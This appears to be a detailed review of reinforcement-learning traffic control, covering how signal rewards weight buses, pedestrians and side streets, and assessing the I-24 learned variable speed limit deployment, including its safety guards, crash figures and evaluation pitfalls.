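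On a road with three signals, the average travel time was 121 seconds in CityFlow, 310 seconds in SUMO with rain and 473 seconds with snow. Some of this increase would occur under any controller, because cars drive more slowly in rain and snow. The main results include no fixed-time or max-pressure controller in the same weather, so they don't show how much of the increase occurs because the policy no longer suits the conditions.

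The researchers also tried to correct the training simulator, CityFlow. One model learns from SUMO data to predict the traffic there after an agent's action. A second model finds the action that would produce the same traffic in CityFlow, which then carries out that action during training instead of the one the agent chose. The agent therefore learns from roughly the results its choice would have had in SUMO.

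With several signals this becomes harder, because the traffic at one depends on what its neighbours do. On a grid of sixteen signals in rain, one large correction for the whole network did not improve the travel time of 486 seconds. Separate corrections for each signal reduced it to 477 seconds, and corrections that took the neighbours into account to 467. In this last version, each correction assumes that the neighbours will act as planned, which is wrong if the program replaces their actions at the same moment. Turnau and colleagues therefore correct only some of the signals at a time.

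On the road with three signals, the best version of the method reduced travel time from 310 to 263 seconds in rain and from 473 to 456 in snow. This removed about a quarter of the increase over CityFlow in rain and a twentieth in snow. These figures are somewhat generous. For the corrected agents, the researchers reported the training round that did best in SUMO, but a city would have to choose a policy before seeing how it performs on the street. They chose the uncorrected agents by their results in CityFlow.

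Missing or faulty sensors have received less attention in these studies than changed traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues, and Pei and colleagues in their 2026 study, assume a correct vehicle count for every lane and leave sensor failures to future work. Ault and Sharon's benchmark offers some indirect evidence, since they varied the kind of information an agent receives. At the single Ingolstadt intersection, MPLight learned a stable policy only with additional measurements, but on tasks with several signals, extra measurements generally made results worse. A policy can therefore depend on its inputs in ways that are hard to predict. A broken detector would also affect max pressure, which needs counts on the roads entering and leaving the intersection, whereas a fixed-time plan needs no detectors.

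## Dividing green time between cars, buses and pedestrians

Most of the controllers described so far try to shorten vehicle queues or delays. When buses and pedestrians use the same intersection, who gets the green can depend on what the controller counts.

### Ten cars, one bus and a pedestrian

Suppose ten cars with one person each are waiting on one road, and a bus with 40 people is waiting on the other. A pedestrian also wants to cross and can do so only while all vehicles have red.

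| Who gets green | Vehicles released | People in vehicles released | All people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bus | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent penalized for each waiting vehicle gets more reward by releasing the cars first, while one penalized for each person in those vehicles gets more by releasing the bus first. Neither penalty includes waiting pedestrians, so the agent has no reason ever to choose the crossing phase.

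Adding the pedestrian to the count helps only to a limited extent. Suppose the crossing phase delays ten people in cars by 20 seconds each. That adds 200 person-seconds of waiting, so the phase reduces the total only if it saves the pedestrian more than 200 seconds. On a busy road, an agent that treats everyone equally could leave one person standing for over three minutes.

Traffic signals can give buses priority without learning. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of max pressure that must serve a waiting bus whenever it detects one, however few people are on board. *OCC-MP* (2024) instead multiplies each movement's usual weight by the average number of people per queued vehicle. If the roads ahead are empty, ten cars with one person each score 10 × 1 = 10, and a bus with 40 people scores 1 × 40 = 40, so the bus goes first. With eight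 people on board, the bus would score 8 and the cars would go first. Many buses have automatic passenger counters, but the controller usually has to use an average for cars, so a car with five people counts the same as one with only a driver.

A learned controller can favour full buses in the same way. In *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026), the reward counts every delayed traveller equally, whether in a car, bus or tram, so a full tram gets priority without a special weight for trams.

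### Equal counting in Melbourne and Charlotte

Pedestrians rarely appear in the reward. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 recent papers on learned control of several signals and found only two that included pedestrians. Their controller, for a simulated corridor of three intersections on Elgin Street in Melbourne, receives a reward equal to minus the number of people delayed. The count includes everyone in a vehicle moving slower than 5 km/h and every pedestrian waiting to cross, all weighted equally.

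One program controls all three signals. It chooses four numbers, which are the total duration of the next two phases, shared by all the signals, and how each of the three signals divides that time between the two phases. A neural network with a separate output for every combination of these numbers would need about 4.8 million outputs. Zhang and colleagues have the network choose each number separately, which takes 188 outputs. They call this action branching.

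The controller had the lowest total delay per person in all seven traffic scenarios. Its lead over the controllers from earlier work was at least 10%, except near the road's capacity, where it shrank to 3%. Pedestrians, however, often waited longer than under a rival. These are the results for off-peak traffic:

| Controller | Delay per vehicle (seconds) | Wait per pedestrian (seconds) | Total delay (thousand person-seconds) |
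|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed green wave | 140 | 316 | 1,103 |
| CMRM, a rival learned controller | 156 | 46 | 1,252 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without branching | 130 | 51 | 1,032 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with branching | 98 | 77 | 866 |

The fixed plan is a poor standard for pedestrians because its formula considers only vehicles, so the last two rows are more informative. Branching made the controller better at its task and cut total delay by 16%, but pedestrians waited 26 seconds longer. The same happened in the two other scenarios where the researchers made this comparison. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people in vehicles greatly outnumber pedestrians on this corridor. If so, better training will not help pedestrians. A city that finds a 77-second wait too long would have to give pedestrians a higher weight or limit their wait with a separate rule.

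In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a 750-metre road on the University of North Carolina at Charlotte campus, with about 2,200 pedestrians and 200 vehicles an hour. One agent controlled an intersection and seven crossings between intersections.

The program's reward also depends on how long people have waited. For pedestrians at one of the seven crossings, the program multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait in seconds and divides by 10. The penalty grows exponentially with the result. If one pedestrian is waiting and the other crossings are empty, the penalty is e¹, or about 3, after 10 seconds and e⁶, or about 403, after a minute. One person who has waited long enough can therefore outweigh a group that has just arrived, which couldn't happen if the program only counted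 people.

Compared with fixed timing, the learned policy reduced the average wait from 5.9 to 2.1 seconds for pedestrians and from 31.3 to 20.8 seconds for vehicles. But the seven crossings on the real road have no signals, and drivers have to yield. In a simulation of that arrangement, pedestrians waited an average of 2.1 seconds and vehicles 20.7 seconds, so at present demand the learned signals would not shorten the average wait. They would prevent conflicts over who goes first, and with twice the traffic they reduced the average vehicle wait from 25.9 to 20.5 seconds.

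### Main roads and side streets

Drivers on a quiet side street are also a minority, and max pressure can leave them waiting because pressure does not depend on how long cars have waited. Two cars on a side street with an empty road ahead produce a pressure of 2 however long they wait, and they get no green while the pressure on the main road stays above 2.

*FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compares signal controllers, none of which uses learning, in a simulation of five signals on Schorndorfer Strasse in Esslingen, Germany, during an afternoon peak. The longest delay of any vehicle averaged 2,677 seconds under the fixed plan, 1,247 under max pressure and 878 under the paper's imitation of the adaptive systems SCOOT and SCATS.

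The standard adaptive system gives more green time to the phase that uses its green time most fully, often the one serving the main road. A modified version reduces this bonus if vehicles on the opposing approaches have accumulated a lot of waiting time. With this version, the longest delay fell to 852 seconds, a small improvement given that this figure typically varied by about 300 seconds between runs.

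Whether the change was fairer to side streets depends on the measure. The gap in average delay between vehicles starting on side streets and those starting on the main road shrank from 6 to 2 seconds, but the gap in median delay grew from 22 to 31 seconds because median delay fell more on the main road. Riehl and colleagues also report that average delay fell by 13 seconds across all vehicles but rose in both groups, which is hard to reconcile. The evidence that max pressure produces very long waits is therefore stronger than the evidence that this change helps side streets.

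### Voting on the goal

All these controllers pursue a goal that their designers fixed in advance. In *Democratizing traffic control in smart cities*, by contrast, Korecki, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train several signal controllers, each for a different goal. Participants with incompatible goals in simulated street networks then voted on which controller would run the intersection. With suitable voting procedures, the result was good on several goals at once, instead of optimal on one and poor on the others.

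In *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023), Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo simulated two one-way roads that cross at a signal. Half the drivers wanted to stop as few times as possible, which also saves fuel, and half wanted to wait as little as possible. The researchers trained one Q-network for each goal.

On its own, the network for stops learned never to change the signal. This minimised the number of stops, because cars on one road never stopped and cars on the other stopped once and waited indefinitely. The network for waiting times switched the signal constantly, so waits were close to zero but cars stopped often.

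In the combined system, the vehicles on the incoming lanes vote every five seconds. Under *majority voting*, only the goal with more votes determines the action. Under *proportional voting*, each goal gets a weight equal to its share of the votes. The program converts each network's estimates for the two actions into scores that add up to 1, then averages the scores using these weights and chooses the action with the higher average.

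Suppose six vehicles vote for fewer stops and four for less waiting, and the networks give these invented scores:

| | Keep the green | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Network for stops | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Network for waiting | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Majority vote | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Proportional vote | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Majority voting keeps the green. Proportional voting switches it, because keeping it would be bad for waiting and only slightly better for stops. The combined system avoids actions that are very bad for one goal in this way. Majority voting is cruder and relies on changes in the mix of vehicles on the incoming lanes, which let each goal win some of the votes. When waiting wins, the network for waiting can release a queue that the network for stops would have left standing.

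Each single-goal network did better on its own goal than either voting method, but both methods did reasonably well on stops and waiting together. Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six traffic levels and equally well at another. At the remaining level, it led to fewer stops but longer waits.

Korecki and colleagues also trained networks on fixed formulas that combine the two goals. In light traffic, a formula that multiplies stops by waiting time beat the proportional vote on both goals. In heavy traffic, each fixed formula did badly on one goal, while the vote did well on both. So designers may not need a vote, but only if they know in advance which formula suits the traffic.

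The scores also depend on the unit of time, which nobody votes on. The program calculates them with the softmax function, which gives the first action a score of e^Q₁ / (e^Q₁ + e^Q₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the network's estimates for the two actions. If these are −10 and −11 seconds, the scores are 0.73 and 0.27. If the same estimates are converted to minutes, the scores are 0.504 and 0.496. Switching from seconds to minutes would therefore leave the waiting goal with almost no influence on the result of a proportional vote, even if every driver voted as before.

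### A bus-priority weight that staff can change

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (Adam and Schmidtner, 2026) describes a policy that lets the operator choose how to balance bus delay against the delay of all vehicles, including buses. Its inputs are the current traffic and a number w between 0 and 1. Bus delay gets weight w, and the delay of all vehicles gets 1 − w. Staff could raise w when buses are running late, without retraining the policy.

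The network separately estimates how each action affects buses and how it affects all vehicles. Suppose giving green to the bus leads to 5 seconds of bus delay and 60 seconds of total delay for all vehicles, while giving it to the cars leads to 30 and 45 seconds. If bus delay has weight w and total delay has weight 1 − w, the weighted delays are 5w + 60(1 − w) for the first choice and 30w + 45(1 − w) for the second. These are equal at w = 0.375, so the cars get green first when w is lower and the bus does when w is higher.

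To learn this for every weight, the agent trains with weights drawn at random, between 0.1 and 0.9 for the first 150,000 decisions and between 0 and 1 for the remaining 350,000. Buses made up only 0.35% of the vehicles in the original traffic data, too few to give the agent much practice, so the researchers added four timetabled bus routes at a time. The reward also includes a penalty if the most delayed tenth of the other vehicles wait more than 120 seconds on average.

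Adam and Schmidtner trained a separate policy for each of 13 simulated intersections and tested each one with 11 weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They compared the policies with an optimised fixed plan and with a rule that extends a green light or starts it early when a bus is approaching. The table gives the average delay in seconds at two of the intersections.

| | Buses, New York | Other vehicles, New York | Buses, Chicago | Other vehicles, Chicago |
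|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 23.2 | 23.2 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| Bus-priority rule | 17.0 | 23.7 | 58.9 | 83.3 |
| Learned, w = 0.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 36.4 | 57.4 |
| Learned, w = 0.5 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 58.3 |
| Learned, w = 0.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 32.9 | 65.3 |

In New York the weight works as intended. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 saves each bus 5.3 seconds and delays every other vehicle by 2.2 seconds. If each bus carries 40 people and every other vehicle carries one, this reduces people's total waiting time as long as there are fewer than about 96 other vehicles per bus. With ten people on each bus, the limit is about 24. The policy cannot account for how full a bus is, because Adam and Schmidtner left passenger numbers out of its observations.

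In Chicago, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 did not help the buses, and it made other vehicles wait longer. The average delay for the most delayed tenth of those vehicles rose from 174 to 198 seconds. Adam and Schmidtner therefore recommend moderate weights for normal operation. They would reserve high weights for exceptional situations, monitor the effects, and lower the weight again if other traffic is delayed too much.

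A single adjustable policy was about as good overall as 11 policies each trained for one weight, but it did not work everywhere. At another Chicago intersection, only one of the 11 weights beat the fixed plan on average for both buses and other traffic, and none beat the bus-priority rule. Other vehicles waited between 81 and 283 seconds depending on the weight, compared with 70 under the fixed plan. The researchers had tuned their training settings at this intersection, so settings tuned for a different site cannot explain the failure. Results tended to be worse at intersections with more phases, but 13 sites are too few to establish a pattern.

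### Who chooses, and who goes undetected

Both methods allow priorities to be set after training, but neither settles who should set them. A bus company would probably want a higher weight than a residents' association on the side street would, and Adam and Schmidtner's policy can use either weight. An adjustable weight at least lets officials compare results before choosing one, as they could with the coverage set that Rădulescu and colleagues describe.

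Voting spreads the power more widely, but only among those who have a vote. In the two-road experiment, every vehicle on an incoming lane has one vote. Under this rule, the ten cars in the example at the start would have ten votes and the bus with 40 people would have one. Giving each passenger a vote would give the bus the majority. The pedestrian and any drivers who have not yet reached the intersection would still have no vote.

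The designers also decide what people can vote for. If nobody has trained a controller for short pedestrian waits, that goal cannot win. Korecki and colleagues suggest that people should also choose the available goals democratically. With two goals, an honest vote is always a voter's best choice, but they warn that with three or more, voters might gain by misrepresenting what they want.

People whom sensors miss are harder to include. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting pedestrians with Bluetooth scanners, which would miss anyone without a suitable device. In Charlotte, Poudel and colleagues estimated pedestrian demand from Wi-Fi logs. They wanted to model typical campus travel, so they excluded devices that appeared on fewer than three days a month, which made up 11.81% of the data. Visitors are therefore missing from the agent's training traffic. Its detectors could still register them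 at a real crossing, but anyone the detectors missed would not affect its decisions.

A person the program has not counted can still get a green if a fixed rule guarantees one. In the Melbourne simulation, the four phases always run in the same order, each with at least 10 seconds of green, and pedestrians can walk alongside the parallel traffic. Everyone therefore gets a turn in every cycle, which lasted between 70 and 112 seconds in off-peak traffic. A limit on the length of each green does not guarantee this. Adam and Schmidtner's 50-second maximum stops one phase from continuing indefinitely, but at an intersection with three or more phases the agent could still alternate between two of them and skip the rest.

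## Speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee

A learned controller has set speed limits for real traffic on Interstate 24 (I-24), a motorway between Nashville and Murfreesboro, whereas the learned signal controllers described so far ran only in simulators. It went live on 8 March 2024 with 67 agents on 17 miles of road. Each agent chose the limit on one gantry, a frame of electronic signs above the lanes. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first system of its kind on a real road.

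### Why the limits change, and who has a say

More than 160,000 vehicles use this part of I-24 on an average day, and traffic stops and starts most mornings. Drivers at 70 mph can reach the end of a queue with little warning. Variable speed limit signs before the queue show lower limits so drivers can slow down in steps. The main purpose is to prevent rear-end crashes, including *secondary crashes*, which happen in the congestion after an earlier crash.

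In theory, variable limits can also keep more traffic moving. Once a queue has formed at a bottleneck, fewer vehicles per hour may get through than before, and slowing the traffic upstream can prevent this. Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), who introduced the design in *MARVEL*, did not pursue this goal because they did not expect enough drivers near Nashville to obey the signs. They wanted to make traffic safer without making journeys much longer.

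The state transport department, TDOT, runs the system and sets the highest limit for each stretch of road. Staff at its traffic management centre log incidents and can lower the maximum during roadworks. The centre requires posted limits to stay close to the speed of the traffic, so that drivers can see the reason for them. Where traffic has to slow down, a national manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, also list as stakeholders the four cities that run the signals on the parallel main road: Nashville, La Vergne, Smyrna and Murfreesboro.

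Drivers can ignore the posted limits. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) compared these limits with the average speed in each lane between September 2023 and April 2024. Compliance was lowest in the fast lane, and lower among morning drivers heading into Nashville than among afternoon drivers leaving it. Gu and Han think people are in more of a hurry on their way to work. Compliance was almost perfect in the slow lane, but vehicles joining and leaving at the ramps may keep speeds down there anyway. Gu and Han recommend enforcement during congested periods, since drivers may otherwise get used to breaking the limits.

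### Five inputs, five limits

Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for all lanes. It uses the average speed and the *occupancy* measured by a nearby radar sensor. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in the sensor's detection zone. The agent also uses the same two measurements for the next agent upstream, where the traffic is coming from, and the limit that the next agent downstream has just chosen.

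The agents decide in order, beginning with the one furthest downstream. If a queue forms at one gantry, the agent there might choose 30 mph. Its upstream neighbour receives that number and can choose 40, and so on up the road. This lets an agent two miles upstream respond to the queue even though it has no measurements from it.

All agents use the same neural network, so a network trained with 8 agents can also run 67. Sharing a network may have harmed MPLight at city intersections. Motorway gantries are more alike than those intersections, although some have a lower maximum speed limit than others.

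### The reward

Each agent has its own reward with three terms. An earlier version also included a reward for the system as a whole, but Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that local terms alone worked better.

The *adaptability* term, A, is −10 if traffic at the agent's sensor is moving at 35 mph or less and the agent posts a speed limit other than 30 mph. Otherwise it is 0.

The *safety* term, S, enforces the 10 mph step. If an agent's limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, S is −2 for every 10 mph of difference. The agent gets a bonus for raising the limit as soon as the rule permits, for example by posting 50 when the next sign downstream shows 40. This discourages it from extending low limits further up the road than necessary.

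The *mobility* term, M, rises from 0 to 1 with the measured traffic speed v, which the formula caps at 70 mph:

M = (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1)

The total reward is 0.2A + 0.3S + 0.5M. The researchers chose these weights by trying out different values.

Suppose traffic is moving at 50 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30. M is about 0.61, which contributes 0.30 to the reward. If the agent posts 40, S is 0 and the total is 0.30. If it posts 70, the difference between the signs is 40 mph, so S is −8 and the total is about −2.10. Mobility has the largest weight, but it contributes at most 0.5, while even the smallest breach of the step rule subtracts 1.2.

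M depends on how fast vehicles are moving, not on the posted speed limit. An agent can raise M only by influencing later traffic, and that influence is probably small if most drivers ignore the limit.

### Training on seven simulated miles

The researchers trained the agents with multi-agent PPO, entirely in simulation, on a 7-mile model of I-24 with 8 agents upstream of a busy on-ramp. In the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the road, enough to create a queue. In the second hour, the inflow fell by half and the queue cleared. Only 5% of simulated drivers obeyed the limits. One training run took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer.

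They then tested the policy with 34 agents on a model of the full 17 miles in one direction. The main baseline was the type of rule-based controller that TDOT used at the time. It posts a limit close to the slowest speed measured nearby and raises the limits upstream in steps of 10 mph. The table shows the longest queue under each controller, as a multiple of the longest queue with a constant limit of 70 mph.

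| Drivers complying | Rule-based limits | Learned limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Both controllers made queues longer. This follows partly from the simulation, in which a bottleneck lets through as many vehicles with a queue as without one, so lower limits can only slow traffic down. In return, both greatly reduced the differences in speed between neighbouring sensors, by 58% to 66%, and the learned controller did about as well as the rules on this measure. (The 5% test also had heavier traffic and two bottlenecks, so the rows differ in more than compliance.)

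The abstract of *MARVEL* states that the learned controller improved mobility by 58.6% compared with the rules. This figure matches the reduction in queue length in the test with 50% compliance. At 5% compliance, the level the researchers expected on I-24, the reduction was 14%.

In the 5% test, agents trained with independent PPO, which has no central critic, failed to post a 30 mph limit in congested traffic about 55 times per run, compared with 19 for multi-agent PPO. Central training had a similar advantage on the five traffic signals in Taoyuan.

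### The safety guards

A penalty makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot rule it out. When all simulated drivers complied, the trained agents still broke the step rule about twice per three-hour run. On the real road, safety guards therefore limit or change the policy's output.

**Action masking** enforces the step rule. The network gives each of the five limits a probability, and before the program picks one, it removes every limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream. If the downstream sign shows 30, the agent can post only 30 or 40. If each agent upstream posts the highest limit it can, a driver approaching at 70 mph passes signs for 60, 50 and 40 before reaching the 30. With gantries about half a mile apart, the first reduced limit appears about a mile and a half before the 30 sign. The rule does not restrict increases, so the first sign after a queue can show 70 even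 if the sign before it shows 30.

**Speed matching** keeps limits close to the actual traffic speed. It applies when the policy chooses either extreme, 30 or 70 mph. If the policy chooses 30, the guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of 10 and posts the result, unless the step rule requires a lower limit. With traffic at 43 mph and 50 on the next sign downstream, it posts 50. If the policy chooses 70 although occupancy is high and traffic is moving at 52 mph, the guard posts 60. Zhang and colleagues (2025) concede that this rules out less intuitive patterns of limits that might dissolve stop-and-go waves, but the traffic centre preferred limits it could explain to drivers.

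The maximum-limit guard lowers any chosen speed limit that is above the legal maximum. The legal maximum is 70 mph on most of the corridor, but 65 or 55 on some stretches. The shared network doesn't receive the legal maximum as an input, so it regularly chooses 70 on those stretches.

The debounce guard prevents a sign from showing a higher limit than both its neighbours. A driver who passes limits of 30, 60 and 50 would speed up and then slow down again. According to the 2025 paper, the guard replaces the middle value with the higher of its neighbours, giving 30, 50 and 50. The team's earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), describes the guard as using the lower neighbouring value, which would produce 30, 30 and 50.

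The traffic centre's own software then checks the limits again before posting them. New versions of the program run for about a month on live sensor data without controlling any signs, so the team can look for unexpected behaviour.

### What "up to 98%" measures

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy controls the signs up to 98% of the time without intervention. They analysed about 34 million decisions from the first six months and counted how often the posted limit was the one the policy had chosen:

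| Decisions that the guards left unchanged | All signs | Signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

The 98% therefore excludes signs with a lower maximum. This is arguably reasonable, since a network without information about the maximum could be expected to exceed it. But the figure also counts choices as the policy's own when action masking had already removed the forbidden options, so it doesn't show how often the policy would have broken the step rule without masking.

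The whole-day average also includes many easy decisions. Six of the 34 westbound signs have a lower maximum, and they account for 17.6% of westbound decisions. The maximum-limit guard changed 16.1% of westbound decisions, so at these six signs the policy chose a limit above the maximum about 90% of the time. Traffic was probably flowing freely for most of that time. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when the limits matter more, the guards changed more than one in eight decisions even at the 70 mph signs.

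CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million decisions and 55 million trips in the first year. Its "98% effectiveness" is the same intervention figure, not a measure of safety.

### From the simulator to real sensors

In the simulator, a sensor at each agent's gantry reported every 60 seconds. On I-24, the sensors stand at irregular distances from the gantries, and the controller receives a 90-second average, updated every 30 seconds. If several sensors lie between two gantries, the program uses the one with the slowest or densest traffic. The simulated training traffic lacked the distinct stop-and-go waves that are common on I-24.

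Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points in one dataset would have to move to match another. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and from the westbound peak on each of ten real days. The simulated datasets were very similar to one another. The real days differed more from one another, and the real and simulated data differed most.

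The researchers conclude that the policy copes well with the mismatch, because the guards rarely had to intervene. This is weak evidence, since a policy could satisfy every guard and still warn drivers too late. They also ran a better test, comparing the policy's warnings with what drivers encountered further down the road.

### Warnings compared with the earlier rules

Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 4.2-mile section of I-24 where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. They reconstructed how vehicles would have moved through the traffic on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. They counted a driver as needing a warning if the vehicle fell below 30 mph before the next gantry, and counted the warning as correct if the last sign showed 30 mph when the vehicle passed it.

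The learned controller warned correctly in 88.6% of these cases, and the latest version of the rule-based controller in 74.4%. The reported 14% improvement is this difference in percentage points. The share of missed warnings fell by more than half, from 25.6% to 11.4%. False warnings were about equally rare for both controllers, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

The comparison is fairly direct because both controllers received the same sensor data at the same time. However, only the learned controller set the signs, so the rule-based controller was judged on traffic it had not influenced. The test also covers just seven gantries in one direction, and it measures almost exactly what the adaptability term trained the agents to do, which is to post 30 mph in slow traffic.

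Better sensors would also help. The learned controller's rate of correct warnings rose to 94.0% when it used camera data instead of radar data as input. When the researchers used radar data both to control the signs and to judge the warnings, the rate appeared to be 98.0%, so the choice of evaluation data alone can change the result by more than nine points.

The researchers also measured how quickly the controllers reacted to unexpected congestion, such as the queue after a crash. They marked 546 such events by hand in data from January to June 2024. On average, the learned controller lowered the limits less than a minute after the congestion began, and the rule-based controller did so after 2.15 minutes, which gives the reported 75% reduction in delay. Incidents appeared in the traffic centre's log more than nine minutes after they began, and some of its staff now treat an unexpected drop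 in the limits as a sign of a possible incident.

Part of this gain may not require learning. The rule-based controller acts only after traffic has crossed thresholds for a set time. Shortening that time would make it respond faster, but perhaps also make it more likely to react to brief fluctuations. Castro and Barbour say the new system allowed TDOT to cut the activation threshold from 3 minutes to 30 seconds.

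### What happened to crashes

The abstract of the 2025 paper states that the system reduced the crash rate by 26% and the secondary crash rate by 50%. These figures compare the year before variable limits began on 20 June 2023 with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While limits were lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While limits were at their maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
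| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper does not explain how the 26% was calculated, but the 14% decrease and the 12% increase add up to that figure. The total number of crashes hardly changed.

The road had no variable limits in the year before, so the researchers ran that year's sensor data through the algorithm to determine when it would have lowered the speed limit. For the year after, they used the system's logs. If the reconstruction lowered the limits more readily than the real system did, some crashes would move from the first row to the second without any change on the road.

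An unchanged total could still be a success, because traffic on I-24 grew by 6.6% and, according to Castro and Barbour, crashes rose by about 19% on nearby I-65 and 9% on I-40 over the same period. If crashes on I-24 had risen at the same rates, there would have been about 46 to 50 a month instead of 42. The traffic centre also recorded a larger share of crashes after the system started, which would hide part of any improvement.

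These results don't isolate the effect of learning. The learned controller ran for only about three and a half months of the year after, and simpler controllers set the limits before that. Zhang and colleagues combined these periods to have more crashes to analyse, so their figures reflect variable limits under both kinds of controller, along with other changes to the road in the same period, such as signs that close individual lanes.

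Castro and Barbour separate the phases using police crash records. They compare each phase with the average for the same dates in two earlier years, which partly accounts for seasonal differences.

| Phase | Crashes before | Crashes after | All crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable limits switched on, June to September 2023 | 448 | 369 | −18% | −17% |
| New rule-based system, September 2023 to February 2024 | 827 | 822 | −1% | 0% |
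| Learned controller, March to December 2024 | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | −23% |

Rear-end crashes fell most under the learned controller, which is encouraging because the speed limits should prevent these crashes. But total crashes fell slightly more in the first phase, before any learned controller was in use. In the last phase, serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 and fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

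TDOT did not want to switch the system off to collect comparison data, because that might have deprived the public of its benefits. TDOT could have avoided this by alternating between the rule-based and the learned controller, for example every week. Drivers would have had variable limits throughout, and any difference in crashes would have come mainly from the choice of controller.

### Later evaluations and the situation in 2026

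Gu and Han studied a longer period, from two years before June 2023 to two years after, and used three other motorway sections around Nashville to estimate what would have happened without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% below this estimate, and crashes with only property damage were 3.8% below. They also report an 18.1% fall in serious-injury crashes, but that figure is unreliable because their table lists 34 such crashes, more than the 29 predicted.

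They found a much smaller fall in secondary crashes than the 50% in the 2025 paper. The number fell by 18.3%, from 213 in the two years before variable limits to 174 in the two years after. (Their text gives 13.8%, which does not match these counts.) The yearly figures are less favourable to the learned controller. There were 97 secondary crashes in the last year before variable limits, 78 in the first year with them and 96 in the second. The second year, from July 2024 to June 2025, began after the learned controller had replaced the rules.

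Drivers also spent more time in congestion. According to Gu and Han, peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, probably because the system lowers limits early and keeps them low. Typical westbound peak delay rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile. Traffic also grew, and westbound journeys had already been getting longer each year, so it is unclear how much of the increase the signs caused. The average westbound peak journey took 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs, 32.5 in the first year and 31.4 in the second.

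Estimates of the project's benefits relative to its cost differ widely. Castro and Barbour calculate benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han calculate $1.13. Castro and Barbour assume a longer lifetime and a lower discount rate, and they value each prevented death at $13.2 million. Gu and Han leave deaths out because there were too few to establish an effect. Both estimates cover the whole corridor project, of which the learned controller is a small part.

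Gu and Han write that they did not evaluate the AI system. They date its deployment to late summer 2025, but the deployment papers and TDOT's report all give March 2024 as the start of learned control.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), posted in July, states in its title that the system led to 14% fewer crashes on the corridor. That figure covers only crashes while limits were lowered, and the summary omits the 12% increase at other times. A second U.S. Department of Transportation summary (2026), on Gu and Han's evaluation, lists ramp metering, which uses signals to control the rate at which vehicles join the motorway, among the planned additions. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, an undated project page, describes the corridor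 as in operation but does not specify which controller sets the limits. The July summary uses data only up to December 2024, so it does not show whether the learned controller was still setting the limits in 2026.

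## AI-timed signals on city streets

Cities also time real traffic signals with software they describe as AI, and several have published results. They often don't disclose whether the software learns by trial and error, or whether each intersection has its own agent. Most results compare traffic before and after the software went live, so they also include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

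### Before and after, or on and off

Suppose a city replaces its old signal timing with a new controller that saves 3 seconds per vehicle in any season. In March, 1,000 vehicles an hour use the intersection. In July the schools are closed and only 900 do, which shortens the delay under either controller. These are the average delays in seconds, with invented numbers:

| | Old timing | New controller |
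|---|---|---|
| March | 60 | 57 |
| July | 45 | 42 |

If the city installs the controller in spring and compares March with July, delay falls 30%, from 60 to 42 seconds, but only 3 of those 18 seconds are due to the controller. If the city installs it in autumn and compares July with the following March, delay rises from 45 to 57 seconds, so the controller appears to increase delay even though it reduces it.

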